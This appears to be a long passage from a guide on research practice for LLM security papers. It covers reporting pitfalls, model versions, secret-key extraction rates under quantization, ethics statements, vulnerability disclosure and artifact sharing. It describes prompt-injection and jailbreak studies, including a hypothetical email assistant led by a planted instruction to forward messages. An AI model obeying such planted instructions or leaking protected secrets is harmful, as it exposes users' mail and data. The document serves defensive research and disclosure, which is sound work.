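In their review of 72 papers from 2023 and 2024, Evertz and colleagues also measured how often authors acknowledge weaknesses of this kind. The papers came from the four security conferences and four software engineering conferences, and each paper's main contribution depended on an LLM. Two of the team's fifteen researchers independently checked each paper for nine pitfalls, then resolved their disagreements.

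They rated a pitfall "present" if it affected the whole paper and "partly present" if it affected some of the results. "Likely present" meant they had good reason to suspect it but no direct evidence. In the table, a dash means the study gives no count.

| Pitfall | Present | Partly present | Likely present | Discussed by the authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version not identified | 53 | 9 | – | 0 |
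| Data leakage | 15 | 5 | 27 | 10 |
| Claims about models that nobody tested | 14 | 19 | 1 | 5 |
| Inputs cut off because they are too long for the model | 14 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| One prompt for every model, or a prompt too vague for the task | 13 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Training on text written by LLMs | 10 | – | – | 0 |
| Labels from an LLM that nobody checked | 8 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Reliance on patterns unrelated to the task | 4 | 1 | 17 | 2 |
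| Training on web data without checking for poisoning | 3 | – | 17 | 0 |

Every paper had at least one pitfall that was present or partly present, so this finding does not depend on pitfalls the reviewers only suspected. Suspected cases do sometimes affect how common an individual pitfall appears. For example, reliance on patterns unrelated to the task was present in 6% of the papers, but the share rises to 31% if partial and likely cases are included.

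Some of the study's percentages don't match its counts. It gives 15.3% for papers with unchecked LLM labels throughout, but 8 of 72 is 11.1%. The count is probably correct, because the study also reports that authors discussed 60% of all cases of this pitfall, which matches 9 of 15. For leakage, including partial and likely cases, the study gives both 65% and 57%, and the counts support 65%. For inputs that were cut off, it gives both 33% and 28%. The counts support 33%, and 28% would fit if partial cases were left out. These discrepancies don't change the overall findings.

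Authors discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that reviewers rated at least likely (about 41 of 261). The rate is low mainly because they discussed just one of at least 74 pitfalls rated only likely, and none of the 62 cases of unidentified model versions. Among the remaining pitfalls that were fully present, they discussed 25 of 81 (31%). This is still a minority, but it suggests that authors are more open about weaknesses they can see than the overall rate indicates.

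Outsiders can't check the individual ratings, because Evertz and colleagues chose not to say which papers had which pitfalls. The reviewers also agreed less about leakage and untested claims than about missing model versions.

### One name, several models

A model snapshot is one exact version of a model, whereas a product name such as "GPT-4" can cover several. Providers update their models, sometimes to make them more resistant to attacks, and may keep the same name. Evertz and colleagues classified the version as unidentified throughout 53 of the papers (73.6%). They applied this label if any relevant detail was missing, so some of the 53 may have named the snapshot but left out something else.

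To see how much the model version matters, researchers repeated an experiment from a paper that identified its model only as GPT-4. The method uses an LLM's answers to a series of questions about a tweet to decide whether the tweet is hateful. The researchers ran it with three OpenAI models.

| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 88.7% | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82.5% | 88.1% | 61.5% |
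| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77.2% | 95.5% | 41.0% |

The first model found twice as much of the hate speech as the last. The percentages would fit a test with 156 hateful tweets, of which the models found 128, 96 and 64, and chance could not explain a gap that large. The models seem to have applied different definitions of hate speech. The oldest model classed a tweet insulting an unvaccinated person as hate directed at a group, while GPT-4.1 classed it as merely toxic because it did not incite violence or hatred. A prompt with a clearer definition might have reduced the difference.

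A reader who knew only that a paper used "GPT-4" could easily have picked any of the three, though they are not really snapshots of a single product. GPT-4.1 is a separate release, and gpt-4-0125-preview appears elsewhere in the study under GPT-4 Turbo.

A second experiment compared snapshots sold under the same name. Each model received a secret key and instructions never to reveal it, then faced 1,000 extraction attempts across 16 types of attack. The November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts, and the January 2024 snapshot revealed it in 16.1%, more than three times as often. The differences among GPT-4 snapshots (9.6% and 8.1%) and among GPT-4 Turbo snapshots (1.8% to 2.3%) were small enough to be due to chance.

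These models are old, and the rates are weak evidence about current ones. A defence tested only on the January snapshot could cut the success rate by two thirds and still leave the model no safer than the undefended November snapshot.

### Quantization

People who run open-weight models on their own computers often use quantized versions, which store each parameter with fewer bits to save memory. The lower precision can change the model's behavior. Evertz and colleagues ran the secret-key test on three models at several quantization levels, using files from two suppliers, Ollama and TheBloke. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

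| Model and supplier | 2 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits | Not quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B, Ollama | 69.5% | 15.5% | 14.3% | 18.2% |
| CodeLlama 7B, TheBloke | 67.4% | 58.2% | 63.3% | 19.4% |
| Llama 2 7B, Ollama | 1.6% | 4.0% | 5.7% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, TheBloke | 13.9% | 29.6% | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Ollama | 32.3% | 16.9% | 10.0% | 21.2% |

Evertz and colleagues conclude that heavily quantized models appear more vulnerable. That is true of CodeLlama and Llama 3.1, but Ollama's version of Llama 2 was least vulnerable at 2 bits. Authors who tested only one level therefore can't predict whether a model would be more or less vulnerable at another. Stating the number of bits is also not enough to identify a model, since "CodeLlama 7B, 8 bits" describes both a model that failed 14% of the time and one that failed 63% of the time.

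### From one model to all models

The same results show why a finding about one model may not hold for others. Attacks that worked 16.1% of the time on one GPT-3.5 snapshot worked 0.1% of the time on one GPT-4o snapshot. Of the 72 papers, 14 made claims throughout about models they had not tested, and another 19 did so in part. The reviewers counted in full only explicit claims, such as a statement that an attack tested on a small Llama model also works on much larger commercial ones, and rated vaguer statements about what "LLMs" can or cannot do as partly present.

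Evertz and colleagues advise authors to name the exact models in their claims. Authors who make claims about a whole class of models need to test a varied sample of it, and should still warn that newer models may behave differently. ACL Rolling Review, the shared review system for the main language-processing conferences, gives reviewers similar instructions. Reviewers should object when authors test models of one size and draw conclusions about LLMs in general, but should not demand tests on a commercial model unless the paper's claim depends on it. Under these rules, a narrower claim also requires fewer experiments.

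### Putting a size on a limitation

Authors can sometimes estimate how much a weakness matters by making it worse on purpose. To measure the effect of data leakage, Evertz and colleagues trained a small code model, CodeT5+, to find vulnerable functions in three datasets, then trained it again with 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the test set added to the training data. The F₁ score rose almost linearly with the share leaked, and a 20% leak raised it by 0.08 to 0.11.

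With such a curve, a paper can replace "leakage may have affected our results" with "if a fifth of our test set had leaked, our F₁ score would be about 0.1 too high". This estimate probably overstates the effect for a large commercial model, because CodeT5+ was trained on the leaked functions ten times with the correct labels, while a large model may have been trained on the same code once, without labels, among a vast amount of other text.

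Cut-off inputs are easier to measure, because authors only have to count them. Of the 15 papers on finding vulnerabilities, eight used at least one model that could process no more than 512 tokens. About half of the vulnerable functions in the three datasets are longer than that. (The study gives averages of 49.3% in its text and 52.8% in a table, and its raw counts give 50.5%.) In one function from the database program PostgreSQL, the flawed line starts at token 692, so these models would never receive it. Authors should report the share of inputs that were too long, and can compare the scores on short and long ones. If the filter in the email paper read only the first 512 tokens, an attacker could put the instruction at the end of a long message, and a test with short emails would overstate the filter's performance.

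The experiment on LLM-written training data is harder to apply to the rated papers. Evertz and colleagues trained a small model on 50,000 code samples, had it write replacements, trained the next model on those, and repeated this for ten generations. The output drifted further and further from the original code. But a paper received the rating "present" if LLM-written text had influenced its model's training at all, and a single round of training on such text mixed with real data may do much less harm.

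### What to record about a model

The recommendations of Evertz and colleagues, together with the details they gave for their own experiments, suggest the following record.

| Item | What to write | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | The full identifier of a hosted model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. For a downloaded model, the repository and the commit hash, a code that identifies one exact state of the files. | One name can cover several versions. |
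| Access | The dates of the tests, and whether they went through the API or the website | A website may add its own instructions and content checks, and both can change. |
| Quantization | The number of bits and the source of the file, or "not disclosed by the provider" | See the two versions of CodeLlama above. |
| System prompt | The full text, or a statement that the authors left the default in place | A vague prompt can make a model look weaker or safer than it would be in use. |
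| Sampling settings | The temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses its words, and any other setting the authors changed | More random settings can raise the success rate over many attempts. |
| Input limit | The maximum length, and how many inputs exceeded it | The model never receives the rest. |
| Changes | Any further training, and any processing of the output | The tested system is no longer the published model. |

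Authors need to record the version of every model in the experiment. The email paper has two models, the assistant and the filter, and would have a third if an LLM judged the results. In the hate speech experiment, a smaller model picked out insulting terms before the main model classified the text, and Evertz and colleagues listed the snapshots of both models.

### When the provider retires a snapshot

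A full identifier is of limited use once the provider has withdrawn the model, because nobody can run the experiment again. A test on the successor is a new experiment, and a different result could mean that the original was wrong or that the model changed. In the hate speech study, the original paper did not even name a snapshot, so Evertz and colleagues could only try the versions that OpenAI still offered, without knowing whether the right one was among them.

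ACL Rolling Review distinguishes between reproducing a result, which means running the same experiment again, and replicating it, which can involve a different model. After a model is retired, results obtained with it can still be replicated but no longer reproduced. NeurIPS accepts papers on closed models with restricted access, but expects other researchers to have some way to reproduce or verify the results.

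Authors can prepare for a model snapshot being retired by saving every output with its prompt. Others can then still check the scoring, though not whether the model would answer the same way again. Authors can also repeat the main experiment on an open-weight model and keep a copy of it if the licence allows. If a replacement appears before the old snapshot is retired, they can test both and report the difference. Microsoft similarly published scores for both versions when it updated its open model Phi-3 mini, and it identified the commit.

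### What conferences require

The rules on limitations are strictest at the language-processing conferences. EMNLP made a limitations section compulsory in 2022, and ACL followed in 2023. ACL Rolling Review has required one since December 2023 and rejects papers without one before review. The section must be titled "Limitations" and come before the references. It does not count towards the page limit and may not contain new results, so an author who wants to state the size of an error has to put the measurement in the main text and refer back to it.

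NeurIPS does not require a separate limitations section, but authors must complete a checklist, which the conference publishes with the paper, and state there whether they discuss the limitations of their work. The discussion should cover strong assumptions and what happens if these fail, the number of datasets and runs, and the conditions under which the method performs poorly. "No" means that the paper has limitations but does not discuss them, and "Not applicable" means that it has none, which is true of few experimental papers.

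The rules have led more authors to include a limitations section. In *What Limits Us?*, Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026) used an LLM to sort the contents of 16,067 limitations sections from ACL and EMNLP papers. Fewer than 10% of papers had such a section before it became compulsory, compared with 97.8% at EMNLP 2022 and 100% by EMNLP 2025.

It is less clear whether readers learn more from these limitations sections. Half are shorter than about 140 to 150 words, and the average section now covers about three kinds of limitation. The most common kind concerns scope, which appeared in about 30% of sections in 2020 and more than 65% in 2025. The fastest-growing version is a warning that the authors tested only models up to a certain size. Readers can tell from this warning which claim is being narrowed, but usually not the direction or size of the possible error.

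Thaeprasit and colleagues also found 90 papers from 2025, or 1.4%, whose limitations section admitted no limitations. Some of these sections only proposed future work, so readers had to infer the limitations. In other limitations sections, authors often followed a limitation with plans for future work or preceded it with a reminder of their strong results, both more often than expected by chance. Authors may do this to soften the admission, but the analysis covered only the order of statements and can't show why authors chose it.

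### Does candour lead to rejection?

Some researchers don't disclose all the limitations they know of because they expect reviewers to use them against the work. In interviews for *REAL ML* (2022), one said they disclosed only some so as not to give reviewers "fuel". Another usually stopped at three or four, and a third worried that a long list would make the work seem less important. One left out possible harms to society because other machine learning papers did not mention them.

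ACL Rolling Review and NeurIPS use almost the same words to reassure authors who fear that admitting limitations will count against them. Both say that reviewers are told not to penalise honesty, and that it would be worse if reviewers found a limitation the paper had concealed. NeurIPS tells reviewers in one of its tracks to generally reward candid authors. ACL (2023) asked its reviewers not to punish authors for thinking seriously about limitations. Under the current rules of ACL Rolling Review, reviewers should not simply copy an author's limitations into their list of weaknesses, and a reviewer who believes that an acknowledged limitation invalidates the work has to explain why.

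Reviewers may not keep these promises. ACL Rolling Review lists copying a paper's stated limitations as a common problem with reviews, which suggests that the fear has some basis. The 72 papers that Evertz and colleagues examined were all accepted even though they left most of the pitfalls undiscussed, so papers can clearly be published without discussing them. But neither that study nor the one by Thaeprasit and colleagues included rejected papers, so they can't show whether candid authors do worse.

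Comparing accepted papers with rejected ones would not settle the matter either, because weaker papers have more limitations to state. A fairer test would be to send the same paper to two groups of reviewers, stating the limitations in one version and omitting them from the other. Researchers would also need to record how many reviewers in the second group found the limitations themselves, since the conferences assume in their advice to authors that many would.

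## Ethics statements and vulnerability disclosure

Authors use an ethics statement to say whom their research could harm, what they did to prevent that harm, and why they went ahead. In the invented email paper, four instructions got past the filter when attackers had a copy of it. If the authors publish those instructions, other researchers can check the result, but fraudsters can use the instructions too.

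### Four principles from the Menlo Report

Around 2009, network researchers disagreed about whether it was acceptable to infiltrate botnets, networks of hijacked computers, to study them. This debate led to the Menlo Report of 2012, according to *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues, 2026), which traces the history of ethics rules at the four security conferences. The Menlo Report adapts the Belmont Report, an older set of principles for medical research, to computing. According to a companion document, computing needs its own version because its studies are larger and faster than medical ones and can harm people who never took part.

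Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Computer Security Research*, checked published papers for the report's four principles. The second column below is based on the signs they looked for. The examples are invented.

| Principle | What it covers | Example for an attack on an email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for persons | Informed consent and the protection of vulnerable people | Ask people before sending test attacks to their inboxes. |
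| Beneficence | Confidentiality, and weighing risks against benefits | Fill the test inbox with invented invoices. |
| Justice | Fair treatment, including fair pay for participants | Pay the people who try to break the filter. |
| Respect for law and public interest | Compliance with laws and regulations | Check data protection law before storing anyone's mail. |

These principles can conflict. Beneficence lets researchers accept a small harm for a large benefit, while respect for persons rules out some actions whatever the benefit, such as experimenting on people without their consent. Hantke and colleagues interviewed researchers, some of whom also found the report hard to act on and too concerned with the problems of its time. The US Department of Homeland Security has since archived the report without naming a replacement.

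### The "hypocrite commits"

The Menlo Report had little visible effect on the four conferences at first. USENIX Security included a single sentence about ethics in its 2013 call for papers, and the other three had mentioned ethics in theirs by 2017. None of the four mentioned the report by name until the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy did in 2022.

By then, an experiment on the Linux kernel had caused a public controversy. To test whether someone could slip vulnerabilities into open-source software, researchers at the University of Minnesota submitted flawed changes to the kernel without telling its developers. The IEEE symposium accepted their paper, known as "hypocrite commits", for 2021, but the researchers withdrew it after the developers objected.

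The researchers had not realised that they were experimenting on the developers who reviewed the changes. During peer review they were told to consult their institutional review board (IRB), the university committee that approves research on human subjects. The board decided that the study did not involve human subjects. Sri Ramulu and colleagues take this as evidence that a board's approval is not enough, because its members may not understand security research well enough to see who it affects.

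In 2022, the IEEE symposium and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees to examine submissions that worry reviewers. Nine of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed mentioned the Linux study as a reason for the growing concern with ethics. One senior researcher considered it only "a catalyst" and gave more weight to a wider change in social attitudes. The conferences had also grown too large for a programme committee to discuss every paper in one room, where its members could once raise ethical concerns.

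### How a committee handles a flagged paper

A reviewer who sees a possible ethical problem flags the paper on the review form. One or two members of the ethics committee then read it, ask the authors questions through the submission system, and try to resolve the problem. They can only recommend a decision to the programme chairs, who make the final one. The chairs have sometimes accepted a controversial paper and printed a statement about its ethics on the first page.

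Authors can often fix problems at this stage such as failing to tell a company about a flaw, but they cannot undo the mistreatment of participants. Most of the people Hantke and colleagues interviewed thought conferences should reject unethical work even if its results are important, but they disagreed about printed statements. Supporters said a statement makes the decision transparent and warns others, while critics said it sets a bad precedent and is missing from preprint copies.

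The committees see only the papers that reviewers flag, and a reviewer who concentrates on the technical content may miss an ethical problem. One interviewee therefore suggested that committees also check a random sample of papers. The committees also review papers after the experiment, when the harm may already have happened. Two senior researchers recalled a service that advised authors earlier, but it closed because few people used it.

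### Changing rules at USENIX Security

For its 2025 symposium, USENIX required every paper to discuss ethics and gave authors extra space for the discussion. In the second of that year's two review cycles, the discussion had to be in a section titled "Ethics considerations", directly before the references. Authors also had to read a set of USENIX guidelines but didn't have to follow them exactly.

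USENIX's 2026 rules were stricter. They required a separate appendix of up to one page, titled "Ethical Considerations". By default, it had to contain a stakeholder analysis, which covers everyone the research may affect. Authors could use another approach if they justified it. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly named.

For 2027, USENIX strongly encourages the appendix but no longer requires it. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every submission, may ask authors for more information, and can reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX expects that papers using established methods will need little ethical analysis, and it wants authors and reviewers to concentrate on new or serious risks.

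The other conferences have left more to the authors' judgement.

| Conference | Who has to discuss ethics | How the conference examines it |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Nobody, but USENIX strongly encourages it | All reviewers assess it |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Authors whose work raises ethical concerns | The chairs of each subject track deal with problems |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | Nobody in 2024, but the call recommended it where relevant | An ethics committee examines flagged papers |
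| NDSS | Nobody in 2024, but the call recommended it where relevant | An ethics committee examines flagged papers |

As of early 2026, only USENIX Security had required an ethics discussion in all papers. ACM CCS requires one in papers that involve, for example, human subjects, user data or vulnerabilities in real systems. It tells authors that IRB approval is neither strictly necessary nor always sufficient, and refers them to the USENIX 2026 policy for detailed guidance. USENIX still refers its 2027 authors to the 2026 guidelines. Those guidelines are therefore the nearest thing the field has to a common standard, although the requirement that all papers discuss ethics has lapsed.

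### How many papers the 2025 rules kept out

Two figures for rejections at USENIX Security 2025 seem to disagree. Hantke and colleagues report a first-cycle rejection rate of over 20%, mainly because of missing ethics sections. In the talk *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security*, Doupé (2025) quotes the programme chairs as saying they rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions (14.7%) for breaking the submission rules.

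The two figures are consistent because the second covers the whole year. Of the 350 rejections, 245 came in the first cycle and 105 in the second. If 245 papers were more than 20% of the first cycle's submissions, that cycle had fewer than 1,225. The second cycle then had more than 1,160, and its rejection rate was at most about 9%. The rate therefore fell by more than half after authors had seen the rules enforced.

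The 350 papers broke various rules, including some unrelated to ethics, and the quoted figures don't separate violations of ethics rules from the others. A missing section also doesn't show whether the research was ethical. Neither figure is therefore the share of papers that USENIX rejected for unethical research.

### What papers contained before the mandate

Sri Ramulu and colleagues read all 1,154 papers that the four conferences published in 2024, when none of them required a discussion of ethics.

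| What the paper contained | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No discussion of ethics | 839 | 72.7% |
| Some discussion of ethics | 315 | 27.3% |
| – in a dedicated section | 270 | 23.4% |
| – elsewhere in the text | 45 | 3.9% |
| Mention of disclosing vulnerabilities | 257 | 22.3% |

The last row overlaps with the others because the researchers recorded disclosure separately and only some authors treated it as part of ethics. Most of the 839 papers presented theory, proofs, system designs or detection methods and did not report specific vulnerabilities or studies of people. Many may have had little to discuss, though a new detection method can also help attackers.

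Of 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 (88%) discussed ethics, compared with 213 (21%) of the other 1,038. Researchers who study people have long had review boards and checklists to prompt them, while those who attack software have mostly relied on the custom of reporting vulnerabilities to the vendor.

Of the 315 papers that discussed ethics, about half (159) weighed harms against benefits. Fewer covered confidentiality (110) or informed consent (89), only 18 dealt with fairness, and 36 named the Menlo Report. Sri Ramulu and colleagues describe the weighing of harms and benefits both as the most common topic and as lacking. Both descriptions fit because it was the most common topic among papers that discussed ethics but appeared in only 14% of all the papers studied.

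Hantke and colleagues found a lower share of papers with ethics-related content for the same year, 22.3%. They used a program to search for phrases such as "ethical considerations", "IRB approval" and "Menlo Report". The program would miss a short ethics section that used none of these phrases, though a human reader would notice it. It could also count papers that never discuss ethics, because its list included "public interest". The two studies may also have covered slightly different sets of papers. The other study reports the same figure, 22.3%, for papers that mention disclosure, but this is a coincidence, because Hantke and colleagues' list contained no terms for disclosure.

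The search covered papers back to 2000 and found almost no ethics vocabulary until the late 2000s. Hantke and colleagues caution that the rise since then need not mean that researchers in general became more concerned about ethics, because the conferences may have published more studies of people.

### What researchers say in interviews

Published ethics statements leave out much of what researchers consider. Sri Ramulu and colleagues interviewed 24 security researchers, several of whom had abandoned ideas because they saw no ethical way to pursue them, and the literature contains no record of those decisions. Most of the interviewees described ethics as avoiding harm or weighing it against benefit, but they had no common standard and often relied on instinct, experience or what an advisor had taught them.

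They also had trouble judging other people's work. One pointed out that reviewers can tell whether a paper discusses the ethical issues, but not whether its authors behaved ethically. Another complained that some colleagues insist ethics is clear-cut, yet would condemn an attack on an American company's firewall and accept one on China's national firewall. Many wanted a permanent body that could advise researchers before they start, but nobody knew who would staff or fund it.

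Hantke and colleagues analysed 99 calls for papers and interviewed ten senior and ten junior researchers. More than half of the interviewees said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their work. One argued that every paper should be required to have one, because the worst problems occur in papers whose authors don't realise that ethics applies to them and so wouldn't write a section voluntarily.

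Others feared that a mandate would lead to box-ticking. Two junior researchers described copying from other papers or using an LLM to write the section. A senior researcher compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which led people to reuse passwords. A programme chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates" the USENIX requirement. Hantke and colleagues still favour a mandate, with clear exceptions for authors who have worked through a few questions and found nothing to discuss.

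Neither study can show whether the mandate improved research, because their counts of papers end in 2024. The interviews show what some researchers think but not how common each view is, and people who agree to talk about ethics probably care about it more than most. Both teams also had links to the rules. Tadayoshi Kohno, a co-author of the first study, had a chairing role on the USENIX ethics committees for 2025 and 2026, and Ben Stock, a co-author of the second, co-chaired the 2026 symposium.

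### What a statement about an attack should cover

For a paper that attacks a model or an agent, the USENIX 2026 guidelines suggest five topics.

USENIX expects researchers to report a vulnerability to the vendor as soon as they find it, because attackers may discover it independently and a fix takes time. Authors who have not reported it before submission need a convincing argument that the delay is in people's interest. In the ethics statement, authors should say whom they told and what happened as a result. USENIX and the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy both let authors contact vendors while a paper is under anonymous review.

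The publication schedule can give the provider time to fix a flaw before it becomes public. If authors report a flaw to the provider by the first USENIX submission deadline for 2027, it would stay out of the proceedings for at least 142 days, until final papers are due. Authors can also ask USENIX to hold the paper back until the symposium opens, almost a year after submission. Posting a preprint in the meantime would make the flaw public sooner.

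**Tests on live services.** An automated attack may send thousands of queries to a commercial model. The provider pays for the computing, its staff may investigate the alarms, and other customers may get slower or altered service. Authors should explain why they could not use a local copy, how they kept the test small, and which risks remained. Similar tests by earlier researchers are not a sufficient reason. The 2025 guidelines called for authors to justify in the paper any breach of the provider's terms of service. Under the 2026 version, they may omit details, presumably because a written admission could expose them to legal action.

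**Human testers.** People who attack a system or receive messages as part of a study should normally know its purpose and risks. If the researchers have to deceive them, for instance to see whether office workers notice a forwarded invoice, the ethics statement should explain why, and the researchers should tell participants the truth afterwards. Authors without access to an IRB should say so.

**Harmful outputs.** Jailbreak studies produce material that somebody has to read. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled thousands of answers. USENIX asks authors to explain how they protected team members from disturbing content and whether the most junior members could make their own decisions about the work. The outputs can also harm outsiders, for example if a paper includes working instructions for a weapon.

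Authors should separately justify doing the research and publishing it, because the balance of harm and benefit may have changed in between. They should state their assumptions, such as how likely criminals are to find the attack on their own. USENIX warns them against choosing a conclusion first and then looking for an argument to support it. USENIX also considers it unethical to foresee a harm, run the experiment anyway, and then offer advice on avoiding that harm.

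### Why a model is harder to report on than a program

Disclosure works best when a flaw has an identifiable cause and one organisation can remove it. For example, if a programmer forgets to check the length of an input, a researcher can tell the maintainer, who adds the check and releases an update. Publishing the flaw then does little harm to anyone who has installed the update. Disclosure doesn't always go this smoothly, even for ordinary software. Researchers told Sri Ramulu and colleagues that they sometimes can't work out who maintains a piece of open-source code, and hardware makers may need far longer than software companies to replace a faulty design.

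A jailbreak or prompt injection is usually not caused by a single faulty line of code. The provider can block the reported wording or train the model to refuse it, but an attacker may get through with different wording, as Nasr and colleagues did against twelve defences. The provider may therefore truthfully say that it has fixed the reported example while the weakness remains.

It can also be unclear who is responsible for fixing a vulnerability. If an email assistant obeys a planted instruction to forward messages, the company that trained the model could make it more resistant, the company that built the assistant could require the user to approve each forwarded message, and the maker of a filter could try to detect the instruction. The same attack may also work on models from several providers, some of them unknown to the authors. For attacks that affect many organisations, USENIX recommends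 a coordinating body such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, so those copies may stay vulnerable.

Researchers may find it hard to tell whether a fix to a model has worked. A patched program no longer crashes on the input that used to crash it, but an attack on a patched model may still work 5% of the time, down from 16%. Part of that drop could be due to chance or an unrelated update. People may also disagree about whether the original behaviour was a vulnerability, since providers already know that their models sometimes fail and publish the failure rates.

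Early disclosure still makes sense because attackers can find a weakness in a model independently, and a provider who hears of it can at least limit what an agent can do. But readers learn less from "we disclosed the attack and the vendor fixed it" when the target is a model rather than a program. A fuller statement would include the model snapshot, the dates, everyone the authors informed, the success rate before and after the change, and whether they tried new wordings. The authors should also say why they are publishing if the weakness remains, and whether they are withholding any of the attack code.

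### A stakeholder analysis of an email attack

Davis, Chen and colleagues (2025) wrote *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* to help authors meet the 2026 requirement. A stakeholder is anyone who can affect the research or be affected by it. Direct stakeholders take part in it or run the systems it examines, while indirect ones feel its consequences. Identifying every stakeholder matters more than labeling each one correctly, and the boundary between the two types is loose in security. The guide's general table lists adversaries as indirect, but its example of a tool for testing network software lists them as direct.

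Suppose the email paper were to include a test of whether the four instructions that got past its filter also work on a commercial email assistant. The researchers could analyse the plan like this.

| Stakeholder | Possible harm | What the authors do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that sells the assistant (direct) | Computing costs, staff time, damage to its reputation | Search for wordings on their own system, send only 20 emails to the live one, and report any success the same day | Some staff time, and bad publicity |
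| Research team (direct) | Closed accounts or legal threats | Check the terms of service and let the student who would run the test decline | A small legal risk |
| Colleagues who attacked the filter (direct) | Unpaid work, or pressure to take part | Pay them and let them stop at any time | Little |
| The assistant's users (indirect) | Fraudsters copy the attack | Test only on accounts the team owns, and delay printing the exact wording | New wordings may work |
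| People who write to those users (indirect) | An attack exposes their messages | Use invented mail in the test | They can't protect themselves, and may not know that the assistant exists |
| Makers of similar assistants (indirect) | They learn of the weakness when criminals do | Inform those the authors can identify | Others get no warning |

The fifth row is easy to miss because the people in it have no contact with the researchers or the company. The first row reduces accuracy, since 20 emails give only a rough success rate. But 20 are enough for the authors' purpose, which is only to show that the weakness exists outside their own test system.

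The principles conflict on where to run the test. Using real users' inboxes would be more realistic, and an author who considered only beneficence might argue that protecting millions of people justifies sending a few harmless test messages. Respect for persons rules this out unless the users agree. The authors use their own accounts and state that their result may differ in a busy inbox. The Minnesota researchers faced a similar choice and tested on developers who had not consented.

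Suppose two of the four instructions work. The company blocks them within a month, but the authors then find a rewording that succeeds. They report that too, and the company replies that it has no general solution. If the authors wait for one, they may never publish, and users will go on trusting the assistant with their invoices. The authors could reasonably publish the success rates and a description of the method, withhold the working messages, and advise companies to require the user's approval before an assistant forwards anything. They would have to admit in the ethics statement that a capable fraudster could probably reconstruct the attack from the description, and argue that the warning is worth that risk.

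## Sharing code, data and attacks

If the email paper is published without the messages that got past its filter, readers cannot check that the messages worked. The same applies to the filter, the test emails and the script that counted the successes. The four security conferences encourage or require authors to release such artifacts, and two also require an open science statement, in which authors list what they share and explain what they withhold.

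### What the statement contains

For 2027, USENIX requires every submission to include an "Open Science" appendix that describes the artifacts and how to access them, or explains why the authors cannot provide them. ACM CCS adopted a similar rule in 2026. It requires authors to list everything needed to evaluate the paper's core contributions, including configuration files and documentation, and to explain how reviewers can access each item during anonymous review.

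The email paper's statement might read: "The anonymous link below leads to the filter's code and weights, the 100 test emails, the scoring script and a log of every attempt. We will publish all of these if the paper is accepted. A separate folder, for reviewers only, holds the messages that got past the filter. We will not publish them, because similar messages still work on a commercial assistant." Readers then know which results they will be able to check.

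USENIX makes sharing artifacts a condition of acceptance. When submitting a paper to the 2026 symposium, authors had to supply their artifacts and justify withholding any of them. If the reviewers rejected the justification, the paper could not be accepted unless the authors shared the artifact. USENIX listed licences, non-disclosure agreements and ethical concerns as possible reasons for withholding artifacts. Its examples included interview transcripts and zero-day exploits, which are attacks on flaws that have no fix yet. Authors who could not share a dataset still had to release their code.

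The three-day grace period for uploading artifacts is new in 2027. Authors cannot change the paper or the link during those days, and afterwards they cannot change the artifacts either. USENIX now lists licensing restrictions, harm to study subjects and "adversarial risk" as reasons for not publishing an artifact. Authors should still share these artifacts with reviewers if they can, and reviewers must keep them confidential.

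The other conferences demand less.

| Conference | Release of artifacts | Committee's check |
|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | A condition of acceptance, with exceptions | Availability for every released artifact; the rest is optional |
| ACM CCS 2026 | Expected where legally, ethically and practically possible | Voluntary in 2025 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2027 | Strongly encouraged | Voluntary |
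| NDSS 2027 | Strongly encouraged | Voluntary, after acceptance |

### Three badges

A separate committee of volunteers evaluates artifacts. In its *Call for AEC Members*, NDSS expects these volunteers to be mainly experienced graduate students and postdocs, who spend 10 to 15 hours on each review.

The USENIX Security 2026 committee checked availability first. Most researchers with accepted papers had a week to put their artifacts in a permanent archive such as Zenodo. GitHub, where most researchers keep their code, did not count because it does not guarantee permanent access. The committee then compared the public version with what reviewers had received and what the paper had promised.

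The later checks were optional. USENIX's *Submission instructions* told authors to write an appendix of up to about three pages that linked each major claim in the paper to the experiment supporting it. Authors also had to warn clearly if the artifact might damage the evaluator's computer. Evaluators and authors then had about four weeks to exchange messages and fix problems. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy awards the same three badges and describes what evaluators look for.

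| Badge | What evaluators check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The artifact is permanently and publicly available. | Whether the code runs |
| Functional | The artifact does what the paper leads readers to expect, and works on other people's machines. | Whether it produces the paper's numbers |
| Reproduced | Evaluators obtain results that support the main claims, within a tolerance and sometimes from a smaller experiment. | Whether the experiment tested the right thing |

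The NDSS committee evaluated 114 artifacts in 2026, according to *Results* on secartifacts, a site that publishes evaluation outcomes. It found 112 available and 97 functional, and reproduced the results of 70. *NDSS — Artifact Evaluation* gives a total of 38 artifacts for 2024. A missing badge doesn't always mean an artifact failed, since conferences commonly let authors choose which badges to apply for.

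A paper can earn all three badges even if its threat model is unsound. Anyone who runs the email paper's 100 fixed messages through the filter will find that none succeed, so the paper could earn every badge without testing an attacker who has a copy of the filter. Likewise, an evaluator who reruns a malware experiment that used a random split will reproduce its inflated score.

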